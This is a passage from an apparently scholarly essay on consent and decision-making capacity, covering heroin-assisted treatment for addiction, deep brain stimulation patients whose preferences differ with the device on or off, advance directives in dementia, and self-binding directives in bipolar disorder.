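Consent to treatment counts only if the patient has decision-making capacity. According to the standard test, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed, this consists of four abilities. Suppose that a man called Emil, whose history is like that of the Geneva patients, is considering a heroin programme. He must be able to:

- understand the relevant information, for example that he could overdose on the clinic's heroin too;
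- appreciate what it means for him, so that he does not think of overdoses as something that happens only to other people;
- reason with it, comparing the programme with the alternatives;
- express a choice.

The test of capacity applies to one decision at one time. Emil might be able to decide about heroin treatment on Monday morning but not on Monday night, or about a hernia operation but not about heroin. A diagnosis does not settle whether he has capacity, and there is no fixed threshold. His choice does not have to be wise, either. Charland (2020) points out in *A Puzzling Anomaly* that a patient who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons may have capacity even if others think the refusal irrational. Some ethicists also require that the patient's values be reasonably stable, because he needs them to weigh risks against benefits.

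### Whether addiction displaces a person's values

Doctors normally presume that an adult has capacity unless there is reason to think otherwise. In 2002 Louis Charland argued that they should reverse this presumption when offering heroin to people severely addicted to it. He held that addiction is inherently compulsive, and that an inflated concern for the drug displaces a person's stable values. Emil might therefore recite every risk correctly and still give the benefits far too much weight. Charland compared this with severe depression, which can change people's values so much that they underestimate risks. In addiction, he thought, the values also keep shifting as the person moves through craving, use and withdrawal.

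Charland did not conclude that heroin trials should stop. He thought that if the risks were low and the benefits high, someone else might consent on the patient's behalf, or doctors might apply a lower standard. He later conceded that his call to suspend the presumption altogether may have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole". By 2020 he claimed only that there are good reasons to doubt the capacity of people like those in the Geneva trial, and therefore to assess it.

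Krieger replies that addicted people keep most of their values, including life, health, companionship and freedom from pain. Someone who injects xylazine, a sedative that causes terrible wounds, desperately wishes it did not cause them and seeks treatment because he does not want to lose a limb. He has conflicting values, as most people do.

However, a value can survive without having much influence on a decision. In *Addiction and autonomy*, Henden (2023) describes an interview in which John, a recovering alcoholic, recalled first leaving a clinic at the age of 50. John knew then that if he kept drinking he would lose his job and probably die, but these facts seemed "dim, distant, blurry" to him. He vividly felt how dull and painful life without alcohol would be, so he bought a litre of vodka and went back to drinking with relief. He gave up alcohol later, after losing his job and, temporarily,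 the use of his legs. When Henden spoke to him, he had been sober for eleven years and much preferred it.

John understood the facts but may not have appreciated them. He was close to being one of Frankfurt's willing addicts, because he was not struggling against a craving he rejected. On Henden's account, people grasp what their options would mean for them through their emotions, and in severe addiction the feelings connected with the drug can crowd out the rest. This account fits Charland's worry better than the idea of constantly shifting values does, since John seems to have been quite consistent. But the case rests on one man's recollection, and he has since come to like the sober life he once dreaded.

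Very few studies have measured capacity in addicted people. Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*, compared 53 Spanish patients who had substance use disorders with 50 people who had ordinary medical complaints such as high blood pressure. One of the patients with substance use disorders dropped out. Each participant read aloud a description of an imaginary drug trial, then answered questions about it in an interview used to score the four abilities.

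| | Addicted patients | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding (out of 26) | 20.1 | 23.0 |
| Appreciation (out of 6) | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Reasoning (out of 8) | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Expressing a choice (out of 2) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Judged to have capacity | 67.3% | 84.0% |

Morán-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that doctors should assume addicted people have capacity unless they are intoxicated, in acute withdrawal or cognitively impaired. They found no statistically significant difference in capacity between the groups, but the result was borderline (p = .05). With so few participants, the gap of 17 percentage points is compatible with a true difference anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. In the comparison group, 16% lacked capacity, so doctors should not take it for granted in other patients either.

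The study cannot settle the argument about heroin, because none of the patients had a heroin use disorder and the imaginary drug was for headaches. Charland claimed that addiction distorts a person's judgment about the drug they are addicted to, and such a person could still judge a headache tablet normally. He also complained that the study did not record how severe the patients' disorders were. As far as he knew in 2020, nobody had used the standard interview with people who were offered heroin at clinics.

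### Whether the desire has to be irresistible

Foddy and Savulescu (2006), in *Addiction and Autonomy*, apply their view of addictive desires as strong, regular appetites to the heroin trials. They argue that an influence removes a person's autonomy only if it is irresistible, and that heroin is not. People stop using it because they are short of money, afraid of arrest or about to have a child. Those who approach researchers about a trial are likely to be sober, and wanting something harmful does not prove that a person is thinking irrationally. On this view, a sober heroin addict is competent to consent. They also argue that the offer does not coerce him, because he can always turn it down and continue as before.

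The Geneva trial partly tests the claim that people who have injected heroin for many years can never refuse it. All 24 people in the waiting group had asked for heroin treatment at the start, but when the clinic was ready to provide it six months later, only nine (38%) accepted. Most of the others were doing well on methadone, and their main reasons for declining were that they were satisfied with their situation and wanted to stop injecting. These people had injected for many years and still turned down free, legal heroin, which counts heavily against the claim.

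It shows less about what they could have refused at the start. By the time they declined, most had been taking an opioid that reduces craving. Charland adds that we do not know whether people who turn down a clinic's heroin then buy some elsewhere. That seems unlikely to explain most of the refusals in Geneva, because the people who declined were doing so well, though the waiting group included people who still used street heroin every day.

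Foddy and Savulescu also use a demanding idea of compulsion. Craigie and Davies (2018), in *Problems of Control*, compare it with English law, under which people lack capacity if a disturbance of the mind leaves them unable to understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Courts have often found that people with severe anorexia cannot weigh information about treatment because their fear of gaining weight overrides every other consideration. These patients choose to refuse food, but the courts treat the choice as compelled because the patients have such severe difficulty controlling it.

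Judges do not seem to apply the same standard to addiction. One court found that Ms X, who had both anorexia and alcohol dependence, lacked capacity to decide about treatment for her anorexia but had capacity to decide about drinking, partly because she took account of the calories in alcohol. Craigie and Davies find this puzzling, since her fear of gaining weight was what deprived her of capacity in the other decision. They suspect that different moral attitudes to the two conditions explain the difference. If doctors assessed Emil the way courts assess people with anorexia, they would have to ask not only whether he can sometimes resist heroin but also how well he can weigh anything against it.

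*Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015) accepts that addiction impairs autonomy even without compulsion, so pointing out that addicts can resist drugs does not answer the objection. But it argues that the impairment affects their choices only in certain circumstances, and it defends their capacity to take part in these programmes.

### Choosing because nothing else seems possible

Emil might be able to resist heroin and still not consent voluntarily. In *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, Henden and Bærøe (2015) borrow a definition from political philosophy under which a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. An option is acceptable if it keeps the person's well-being above some minimum.

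Henden explains in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* that what a person believes about her options matters to whether she consents voluntarily. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does not act voluntarily, even if the robbery later turns out to be a prank. Someone offered a job so attractive that she literally cannot refuse may still accept it voluntarily, because she takes it for its attractions and not because she lacks alternatives. An irresistible desire is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make consent involuntary.

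Henden and Bærøe then consider how the options may look to a patient like Emil. He can no longer bear the life of a street heroin user. Perhaps he could abstain, but he is depressed and has failed many times, so he does not believe he could, and it is hard to seriously intend to do something one expects to fail at. The clinic is tolerable, though he is not keen to attend three times a day. If he signs up only because he thinks nothing else is left, his consent is not voluntary. Henden and Bærøe admit they have no direct evidence of how patients reason, and they recommend assessing each patient individually.

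They do offer one piece of indirect evidence. They say that only a third of participants in the Swiss trials chose heroin when they had the choice, and infer that patients do not value the programme very highly. But that figure comes from the Geneva trial and covers only the 24 people who had to wait, nine of whom then accepted. Of the 27 people who could start at once, 26 did, and 25 stayed for the full six months. Most of those who declined after waiting had found something that suited them better, so their refusals are weak evidence of how much the programme appeals to people who have not.

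The Geneva results support Henden and Bærøe in a different way. Everyone in the waiting group had failed in at least two treatments and had asked for heroin, so many of them probably thought that other treatments would not work for them. Most of those who later declined heroin then did well on methadone. Their earlier pessimism, if they had it, was mistaken. (Henden's list of the patient's options consists of the clinic, the street and abstinence, which leaves out the alternative that most of the Geneva decliners took.)

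The definition is too strict. A man with gangrene may agree to an amputation only because the alternative is death. By this definition he does not consent voluntarily, but nobody thinks the surgeon lacks his permission. A robbery victim's case is different because the robber created the threat and profits from it. The surgeon did not cause the gangrene, and the clinic did not make Emil's life on the street unbearable.

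Still, a surgeon who knew that antibiotics might save the leg would have to tell the patient so. Henden and Bærøe are most persuasive when Emil wrongly believes he has no alternative and a doctor could correct him. Henden suggests giving patients better information and strengthening their confidence that they can abstain. But if Emil has properly tried everything else and it has failed, his consent resembles that of the man with gangrene.

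### Choosing between two supplies of heroin

Krieger thinks the debate has focused on the wrong choice. Addiction makes it hard for Emil to choose whether to use heroin, but it need not affect his choice between two ways of getting it. If he were offered a small bag of strong heroin or a large bag of weak heroin, each containing the same amount of the drug, his addiction would not determine which he took. A heroin programme similarly offers him a medical supply in place of some or all of his street supply. If he prefers the medical supply, it is probably because, like people without an addiction, he does not want to be poisoned, infected or arrested.

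This argument does not depend on whether addictive desires are irresistible. Even if Emil could not go a day without heroin, he could still have sensible views about where to get it. The argument also conflicts with Henden and Bærøe's. They think that the worse the street becomes, the more reason there is to doubt that Emil chooses the clinic voluntarily, whereas Krieger thinks the dangers of the street give him an excellent reason to choose it. Krieger's view is more plausible here, because a person can freely base a decision on a danger that nobody at the clinic created.

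The two supplies differ more than the two bags do, though. The clinic's heroin may be free and is certain to arrive, which would appeal to someone who simply wanted more heroin. This does not discredit the patient's choice, because not having to steal or deal to pay for the drug is also a large part of the treatment's benefit.

A bigger difficulty is that Emil may not be choosing between the clinic and the street. Krieger defends prescribing heroin only as a last resort, after the alternatives have failed. The Geneva patients had tried an average of eight treatments, yet many of those who had to wait did well on another attempt at methadone. For them, the choice was between prescribed heroin and methadone, and addiction may well affect how a person makes that choice. Perneger and colleagues suggest that some people fail on oral substitutes because they need the high that injecting produces.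 So Krieger's argument works best for a patient who would otherwise certainly go on using street heroin, and doctors cannot always tell who that is.

### What craving does to the value of a dose

Krieger accepts that addiction can distort even a choice between sources of heroin when one of them is available sooner. People with addictions discount later rewards unusually steeply when the alternative is a drug they can have now. A common formula for this is

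present value = value when it arrives / (1 + k × delay),

where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day for Emil, and that he values a place in the heroin programme at 10 and another attempt at methadone at 30. The first injection would come at once, but the benefits of methadone would take five days to appear. If both treatments could start today, heroin would be worth 10 to him and methadone 30/6 = 5, so he would choose heroin. If both would start in a week, heroin would be worth 10/8 = 1.25 and methadone 30/13 ≈ 2.3, and he would choose methadone. He has the same information both times.

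A doctor could therefore remove much of the distortion by holding the consent interview some time before the first injection. Krieger says that withdrawal cannot compel consent to a treatment far enough in the future, though it can still impair reasoning. But delay corrects only for impatience. Craving might also raise the value Emil places on heroin no matter when he will receive it, much as people who shop while hungry buy too much food for the week. If craving doubled that value to 20, the programme would be worth 20/8 = 2.5 even with a week's wait, and he would again choose it over methadone. The interview therefore needs to take place some days before treatment begins and at a time when he is not craving heroin.

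Ethicists usually worry about capacity during intoxication and withdrawal and assume that it is normal in between. Charland doubts this, because someone who injects several times a day goes through the whole cycle within hours, and an unexpected trigger can set off craving at any point in it. Emil may have capacity at ten in the morning and lack it by noon. Several of the Geneva patients still felt craving before their injections but said they did not mind, because they knew the next dose would come on time. An uncertain supply may therefore cause some of the distress that makes the initial decision difficult.

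### Valid consent and good treatment

Emil can give valid consent to a treatment that is not the best one for him. If he has capacity, knows that methadone might work and still prefers heroin, the clinic does not wrong him by providing it, even if methadone would have been better for him. Conversely, he might be unable to give valid consent to a treatment that would save his life, because he lacks capacity on the day the doctor asks.

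How well an addicted person's choice shows what is good for him depends on the options. If he prefers the clinic to the street, he gets heroin either way, so his addiction has little effect on the preference, which is decent evidence that the clinic is better for him. His preference for heroin over methadone is much weaker evidence, because the addiction pushes him toward heroin. Choosing methadone would be stronger evidence because he would be choosing against that influence. The refusals in Geneva are informative for the same reason, and they are consistent with what happened to the people who refused.

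Doctors do not have to rely on Emil's choice to find out whether the treatment works, because they have the trials. Trial results are less likely than a patient's approval to be distorted by the drug, particularly when they measure arrests or infections rather than how he says he feels. The trials compare treatments for people who are already severely addicted, so they do not show that heroin is good for people in general.

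Anna's story is not purely imaginary, since Charland notes that human traffickers do use opioids to control their victims. If she escapes, methadone repeatedly fails, and she enters a heroin clinic, her consent may permit a nurse to give her the drug, and the trials suggest that she will be better off with it than on the street. Neither her consent nor this benefit would justify what her captor did, because the captor acted without her permission and caused the condition that the treatment relieves.

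### How to ask

The proposed safeguards follow from these disagreements. Krieger, like Foddy and Savulescu, wants doctors to ask for consent when the patient is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal. Krieger also requires a formal diagnosis, a careful comparison of risks and benefits, and evidence that other treatments have failed. Charland would add an individual assessment when there is reason for doubt. The standard interview is short for such an important decision, at about 15 to 20 minutes, but Henden doubts that it captures the emotional side of appreciation. A case like John's would need a longer conversation about what the patient thinks his life could be like.

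If a patient lacks capacity, Henden and Bærøe suggest that someone with no part in the study, such as a relative, could decide for him. They also compare the harms of different policies. Presuming that every heroin addict lacks capacity could leave some of them on the street, where they would be much worse off, while presuming that they all have capacity could lead some who might have managed without heroin to settle for it. They conclude that assessing patients one by one carries the least risk, although this depends on how often assessors make mistakes, which nobody has measured for heroin.

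In a research trial, patients also need to appreciate how the treatment will end. When the Dutch trials stopped providing heroin, 94 of the 115 people who had responded to it quickly got worse. *Yet they failed to do so*, which draws on the experiences of participants in the Canadian NAOMI trial, reports that they received heroin or a similar drug for a year. They then had a three-month transition in which they could try conventional treatments, and after that the trial offered them nothing more. Someone who badly wants the first injection may find it very hard to imagine what losing the supply a year later will be like.

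## Brain stimulation: one patient with two sets of preferences

A doctor who suspects that craving is behind Emil's choice can wait for the craving to ease, but cannot switch off his addiction and ask him again. Doctors can, however, switch off deep brain stimulation and ask the patient again. For this treatment, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device under the skin of the chest, which sends a current through them. It is mostly used for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, though some people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder also receive it, and researchers are trying it for depression, anorexia and addiction. Nobody knows exactly how it works. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) mentions the hypothesis that the current inhibits nearby neurons, with much the same effect as destroying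 them, but only while it flows.

The current sometimes changes a person's mood and judgment as well as their movements. Switching it off removes most of these effects, usually within a few hours. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes effects that wear off on their own, as a cold does, from effects that people can end and restart when they choose. Patients can control many effects of stimulation in this second way, so they can try life with and without the current before choosing between them. A heroin user can't make the same comparison, because sensitisation can outlast the drug.

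Switching off the current does not fully return a patient to how they were before surgery. The electrodes scar the brain a little, and some patients who had stimulation for more than four and a half years kept part of its benefit after it stopped. Patients also remember what happened while the current was on.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

Horstkötter and de Wert (2020), in *Ethical Considerations*, retell a Dutch case that Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004. Parkinson's disease had left a man bedridden, and brain stimulation allowed him to move well again. Three years later he was in a psychiatric ward against his will. The stimulation had made him manic, chaotic and megalomaniac. He had caused serious trouble for his family and his finances, and he no longer had decision-making capacity. Ordinary psychiatric treatment did not help. Changing the settings ended the mania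 and restored his capacity but left him bedridden again. His doctors could find no acceptable setting in between, so he could either be bedridden in a nursing home or manic in a psychiatric ward.

His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, and he chose to have it on and live in the ward. They arranged to switch it off from time to time so that he could reconsider.

This is unusually good consent. The man had capacity when he gave it, he had lived in both conditions, and the current was not producing his approval. An answer given while he was manic would have told the doctors very little, because mania would probably have made him want to stay as he was whether or not it was good for him. But his condition with the current off may also have influenced his answer, since a man who cannot get out of bed may give too much weight to moving, much as Emil may give too much weight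 to the next dose when he is in withdrawal. The later reviews would reveal a change of mind, but they would not correct for this influence, because he would be bedridden again during each of them.

### Two patients who asked to stay happy

A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. After the battery ran down, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tested settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the patient to rate his well-being and anxiety out of 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, reports that his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8 at 1 volt, and 3 and 6 at 2 volts. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts it was "fantastic but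 a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks, but Synofzik refused.

The man made this request at 3 volts, so he was not euphoric at the time. But he had experienced 4 volts the day before, and a short experience of intense reward may leave a person wanting more of it. His ratings are more informative than his request, since they suggest he actually felt better at 4 volts. However, they cover only a few minutes and do not show how he would have lived at that setting for a year.

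Synofzik told him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, because people need to be able to experience good events as good. Synofzik and two colleagues also wrote that patients do not set their own pacemakers. Frank objects that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. That is plausible for how a mood feels, but people may be much worse at predicting how it will affect their lives. Frank herself describes an American woman, reported in a medical journal in 1986, who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and could adjust the current. She found high settings erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, repeatedly disturbed her heart rhythm, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. She sought help only when her family pressed her to. Nobody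 knows how the German man would have fared, because he soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a young woman whose compulsions did not diminish after surgery. At one setting of the device, she suddenly felt very happy and begged her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, not to change it. Denys replied that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

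Schermer thinks it unlikely, though possible, that the setting improved the woman's life. She relies on L. W. Sumner's theory that a person is well off if she judges her life to be going well and experiences it that way, as long as she knows the relevant facts and her values are her own. The woman's compulsions probably restricted her as much as before. Schermer expects that if the woman fully recognised this, and knew that the current was causing her mood, she would feel that she was living an illusion. This prediction seems too confident, since many people owe their cheerfulness to temperament or to a pill and do not think less of it when they find out. Schermer accepts that if the woman knew all this and still judged her life better with the device on, it would be better.

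It is also unclear whether the woman's wish was her own. Schermer follows philosophers who rely on the person's judgment after a change. On this view, a new outlook is her own if she knows how it arose and approves of it. Merkel and colleagues instead require her approval beforehand. If only later approval counts, the test has the same weakness as Frankfurt's, because a setting that raises her mood enough will also make her approve of the setting. Schermer says it would be reassuring if the woman approved both with the device on and with it off, but does not think her autonomy requires this. Her approval in both states matters more for judging whether the setting benefits her than for judging whether she is autonomous.

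Denys would not have been obliged to grant the request even if it had been autonomous. Schermer points out that respect for autonomy protects patients from unwanted interference but does not entitle them to any treatment they want. This supports Synofzik, who only declined to turn the current up. It supports Denys less, because switching off a device already working in the woman's head looks more like interfering with her than declining to help.

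### How much stimulation changes people

Cases like these are not typical. Horstkötter and de Wert note that mania and similar side effects have become far less common as surgeons have learned more about where to place the electrodes. They also cite an early interview study in which 19 of 29 Parkinson's patients said they no longer recognised themselves as the same person. But a person who has been ill for years may feel unlike herself simply because she has recovered. Some patients have no idea what to do with their time, or find that their families suddenly expect much more of them, which clinicians call the burden of normality.

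Ethicists have often written as though stimulation were known to change people's personalities. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues disputed this in a paper, calling the claim a bubble. UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation*, which summarises a discussion of that paper, reports that more than 1,500 publications contain little robust evidence of such changes. Participants in the discussion also warned against generalising across studies of different uses of the treatment. The shortage of good evidence is a reason not to discount what a patient wants just because she has an electrode in her brain, though it does not prove that personality changes are rare.

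### Asking in both states

Meier and D'Sa recommend that if a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity, doctors should turn the device off if it is on, or on if it is off, at least once and assess her again. They base this on English law, which requires all practicable steps to help a patient decide for herself. Stimulation can give a patient capacity or take it away. The Dutch patient could make decisions only with the current off, while Margaret, a hypothetical patient with epilepsy, has seizures and cannot retain and weigh information unless it is on. Meier and D'Sa distinguish these effects on capacity from effects on what a patient with capacity chooses.

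Their example of an effect on choice is Ruth, who has stimulation for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. She can have a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a harder one that might remove it. She has capacity whether the device is on or off. When it is on, her mood is low and the risks and long recovery seem intolerable to her, but when it is off, she feels able to face the harder operation. Ruth is fictional, but studies have found that stimulation can alter patients' moods and aversion to risk.

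If a patient gives the same answer in both states, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further. They describe five ways to proceed if her answers differ.

| Strategy | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow her answer in her usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | Her settings may have to change later |
| Follow her latest answer | It is closest to the treatment, and she has had the most time to think | She may have spent hardly any time in the state in which she gave it |
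| Follow her earliest answer | She will often have given it in her usual state | The timing is arbitrary, she has had the least time to think, and the law lets a patient with capacity change her mind |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again | She can see how the device affects her thinking | She must still judge those reasons in one state or the other, and the process takes a lot of time |
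| Change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states | The disagreement disappears | Suitable treatments may not exist, and she may be left with little real choice |

Showing Ruth her earlier reasons seems the most promising of these, because it might uncover a plain mistake. But Meier and D'Sa warn that patients often cannot separate the influence of the current from their own reasoning, since both seem part of one coherent story. If Ruth rejects her gloomy reasons when the device is off and her hopeful ones when it is on, she has no third state in which to decide between them. A doctor could ask which answer fits better with the rest of her life, but few doctors know their patients well enough to say.

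Different answers can still tell an observer something. Suppose that the harder operation is as likely as not to be better for Ruth. With the device off, she would accept it with probability 90% if it were better for her and 20% if it were not. Low mood reduces these figures to 50% and 5% when the device is on. If her answers are otherwise independent, and she accepts with the device off and refuses with it on, the probability that the operation is better for her is

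(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.45 / 0.64 ≈ 70%.

| Device off | Device on | Probability that the operation is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts | Accepts | 98% |
| Accepts | Refuses | 70% |
| Refuses | Accepts | 56% |
| Refuses | Refuses | 6% |

Her refusal with the device on lowers the probability only from 82% to 70%, because low mood makes refusal fairly likely either way. The calculation depends on two questionable assumptions. One is that her answers are independent, though Ruth will remember her first answer and may want to be consistent. The other is that she judges better with the device off.

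Her doctors still may not overrule her. Meier and D'Sa stress that when a patient has capacity, doctors may only inform, discuss and recommend. Ruth may refuse to have the device switched off at all, and she keeps the right to decide about the operation. Asking twice is riskier for people who receive stimulation for a psychiatric disorder, because switching it off may cause them extreme distress or put them in danger.

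### Unaltered, or merely earlier

What Ruth says with the device off may seem to be her real opinion. In most cases of altering influence, the unaltered preference also comes first, as Anna's refusal did, so it is hard to tell whether its authority comes from being unaltered or from being earlier. Ruth's device can be switched on and off, which lets us separate the two. If her doctors see her on Monday with the device on and on Tuesday with it off, her unstimulated answer comes later. It would be strange to think that this makes it worse evidence, or that reversing the appointments would make it better.

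But the preferences a patient has with the device off may also be altered. With it off, Ruth has untreated Parkinson's disease, which can affect mood too. Denys's patient had a disorder that may have shaped her wishes for years. Meier and D'Sa add that a device can become part of a patient's identity over time, so her authentic preferences may sometimes be those she has with it on. They do not recommend one strategy over the others, partly because they think this would require choosing among many rival theories of authenticity.

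Doctors can make some progress without such a theory by asking what Ruth gets wrong in each state. Suppose her surgeons put the risk of a serious complication at 10%. If she hears this with the device on and still feels sure she will have one, her low mood is distorting her judgment of the facts. If she judges the risk correctly but minds it more, she is not making a mistake. Doctors then have good reason to follow the answer she gives in her usual state, because she will probably be in that state while she recovers.

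### Deciding for a later self

The Dutch patient decided, while he could think clearly, how his doctors should treat him when he could not. People do something similar when they write advance directives, which are instructions about their medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide. Philosophers have debated these directives mostly in cases of dementia, where nobody can restore the patient's earlier state to check what they would want.

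In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded that we should respect people's unwise choices because autonomy allows people to shape their lives by their own values, including by deciding how their lives will end. Another possible reason is that people usually know their own interests best, but this does not explain why we let people smoke when they admit that it is bad for them. If it were the only reason, advance directives would also deserve little respect, because people are poor judges of what they would want in conditions they have never experienced.

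Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, Dworkin would give him the blood. If an accident has temporarily deranged him, and he would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered, Dworkin would withhold it. The cases differ because the man changed his mind while competent only in the first. His future regret doesn't explain the difference, since Dworkin would grant the competent request even if the man were certain to regret it the next day. Dworkin accepted the harsh implication that a demented patient who pleads for treatment he once refused has no right of autonomy to receive it. We may be unable to bring ourselves to refuse him, but Dworkin thought that treating him would violate his autonomy.

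Rebecca Dresser, in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, published the same year, sided with the present patient. People often revise their idea of a life worth living when they become ill, but a patient who has lost capacity cannot revise her directive to match. She can no longer value having made it, so following it gives her no present benefit and may seriously harm her, either by refusing treatment when she now enjoys her days or by requiring it when it now brings her only suffering.

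Dresser also feared that appeals to a patient's past wishes can conceal other people's interests. In one American case, a court allowed doctors to stop dialysis for a senile but conscious man of 78 because his wife and son said he would have wanted this. The court cited no clear evidence of his earlier views, and according to press reports he had told his nurses he wanted to live. This objection applies more to guessing what someone would have wanted than to following what he wrote, and Dworkin also held that only an actual past decision counts.

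### Whether the later patient is someone else

Dresser's more radical argument concerns personal identity. Parfit held that what connects a person over time is a matter of degree and depends on links such as memories, intentions and beliefs. He imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The man signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. Years later he asks her to let him revoke the document. She might reasonably think that he cannot release her from her promise, because the man she made it to is gone. Dresser, by contrast, argues that if dementia has broken nearly all the links, the person who signed an advance directive has no more right than a stranger to decide what happens to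 the patient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes several replies. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that even if the earlier individual no longer exists, she has something like a property right over her successor, provided that the successor is not a person. This is hard to accept if the successor can still suffer. Jeff McMahan held that the same individual survives dementia, but that her earlier and later selves have less reason for self-interested concern about each other as the psychological links between them weaken. He still gave priority to the earlier self when their interests conflict, partly because hers belong to the longer and more unified part of the life.

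The identity argument seems least convincing for patients with stimulators. The Dutch patient is more naturally described as one man with two conditions, who remembers at least some of each, than as different people. It is hard to believe that a new person appeared each time his doctors turned on the current and vanished when they turned it off. If that were true, the man in the nursing bed would have had no right to commit the man in the ward to living there.

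Even if the patient is the same person throughout, her earlier wishes may not determine what is good for her now. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins 2014) describes Rupina, who wrote when she was well that she wanted no treatment for any potentially fatal illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She now has the disease, and she is mostly content, cares about many things and fears death. Hawkins argues that if Rupina catches pneumonia, antibiotics are best for her, but leaves open whether respect for her autonomy might still require doctors to withhold them.

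### Values a person never gave up

Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, thinks that some past values still bear on a person's good. His example is Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she once cared about keeping in the family. Agnieszka Jaworska had argued that a person's present outlook should prevail as long as she can still value or care about things, and that her past values matter only once she has lost this ability. Franklin-Hall objects that, on Jaworska's view, the heirlooms oddly no longer matter to Ms. Bell's good at 85, when she still cares about pleasing her neighbours, but begin to matter again at 88 if she can no longer care about anything.

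Franklin-Hall proposes looking at each value separately and asking whether the person is answerable for having dropped it. She is answerable if she can still understand and appreciate why she used to hold it. An ordinary person who changes her mind has revised her values, so the old ones no longer count. But if Ms. Bell can no longer grasp why the heirlooms mattered because of her dementia, she never revised that value, and it remains part of her good alongside the pleasure she takes in giving. When the two conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining that Ms. Bell, just before her illness, could observe her present self with sympathy, knowing she was about to take that self's place, and say what she would want.

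This works well for the Dutch patient. If he cannot appreciate the reasons for his old caution about money while manic, he has not given up that caution, and his family would serve his interests by guarding his savings. The German man could presumably explain why a normal mood had once seemed enough, so his wish for a higher setting counts as a real revision.

The test works less well for the stronger drug that made Anna glad to want heroin. She may still fully understand why she fought on the first day. If so, by this test she is answerable for no longer caring, and her old refusal stops bearing on what is good for her. Franklin-Hall could reply that she has lost her emotional appreciation of her reasons for refusing. But he also describes Don, a contented father who finds his former wish to stay a bachelor alien, and counts him as answerable because he can see what once appealed to him,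 as Anna can. Franklin-Hall deliberately leaves manipulation aside. An influence can change what a person cares about without damaging her understanding, so his test needs a further condition to deal with manipulation.

### Self-binding directives

Some people expect to lose their judgment for a few weeks and then recover it. Suppose Felix has bipolar disorder. When he is manic, he barely sleeps, gives away money and insists he has never been better. When he is well, he writes a directive asking his doctors to admit him to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if he objects. People often call such documents Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely.

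Felix's case is easier than Rupina's in one respect, because he will recover and have to live with whatever he did. Dresser's worry about burdening a patient for the sake of a former self also has less force, since the treatment is meant to help the patient who receives it. Dworkin's example of the deranged Jehovah's Witness seems to support following the directive too. But Felix wants help early, when he may still have capacity, and if he does, Dworkin would treat his objection as a genuine change of mind. If the doctors wait until he has clearly lost capacity, he may already have spent his savings.

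Franklin-Hall's idea of answerability, which he has also applied to Ulysses contracts, suggests asking whether Felix can still appreciate why he wrote the directive. Early in an episode, he might be unable to do so even if he passes a general test of capacity. His refusal has a strong claim to respect if he can discuss his last episode and explain what he feared, but a much weaker one if he can only repeat that he feels wonderful. Dworkin held that autonomy is a capacity to give structure to a continuing life, and doubted that a patient who wants contradictory things each time he becomes lucid has that capacity at all. Felix's directive is therefore more credible if he has confirmed it every time he has been well.

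Patients mostly seem to favour self-binding directives. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. 82% endorsed the directives and 12% rejected them. Of those in favour, 89% gave as a reason that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Those who rejected the directives cited practical problems and human rights, and some argued that what they think during an episode is valid.

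The respondents were self-selected, and approving of such directives in a survey is easier than signing one. Most were also presumably well at the time, so the survey is rather like asking Ruth only when the device is off. Still, they have repeatedly been both well and ill, and they have a specific reason for distrusting one of those states. It would be useful to know how many would still approve during an episode, when mania would push them towards rejecting the directive.

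The Dutch patient may need a directive of this kind too. His periodic reviews depend on someone switching off the current while he is manic, and he may object. If he agreed to the reviews while he had capacity, his doctors can appeal to that agreement when they override him. Without the reviews, a decision he made on one clear-headed day would stay in force for the rest of his life.

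## Approval given after treatment: does later consent justify it?

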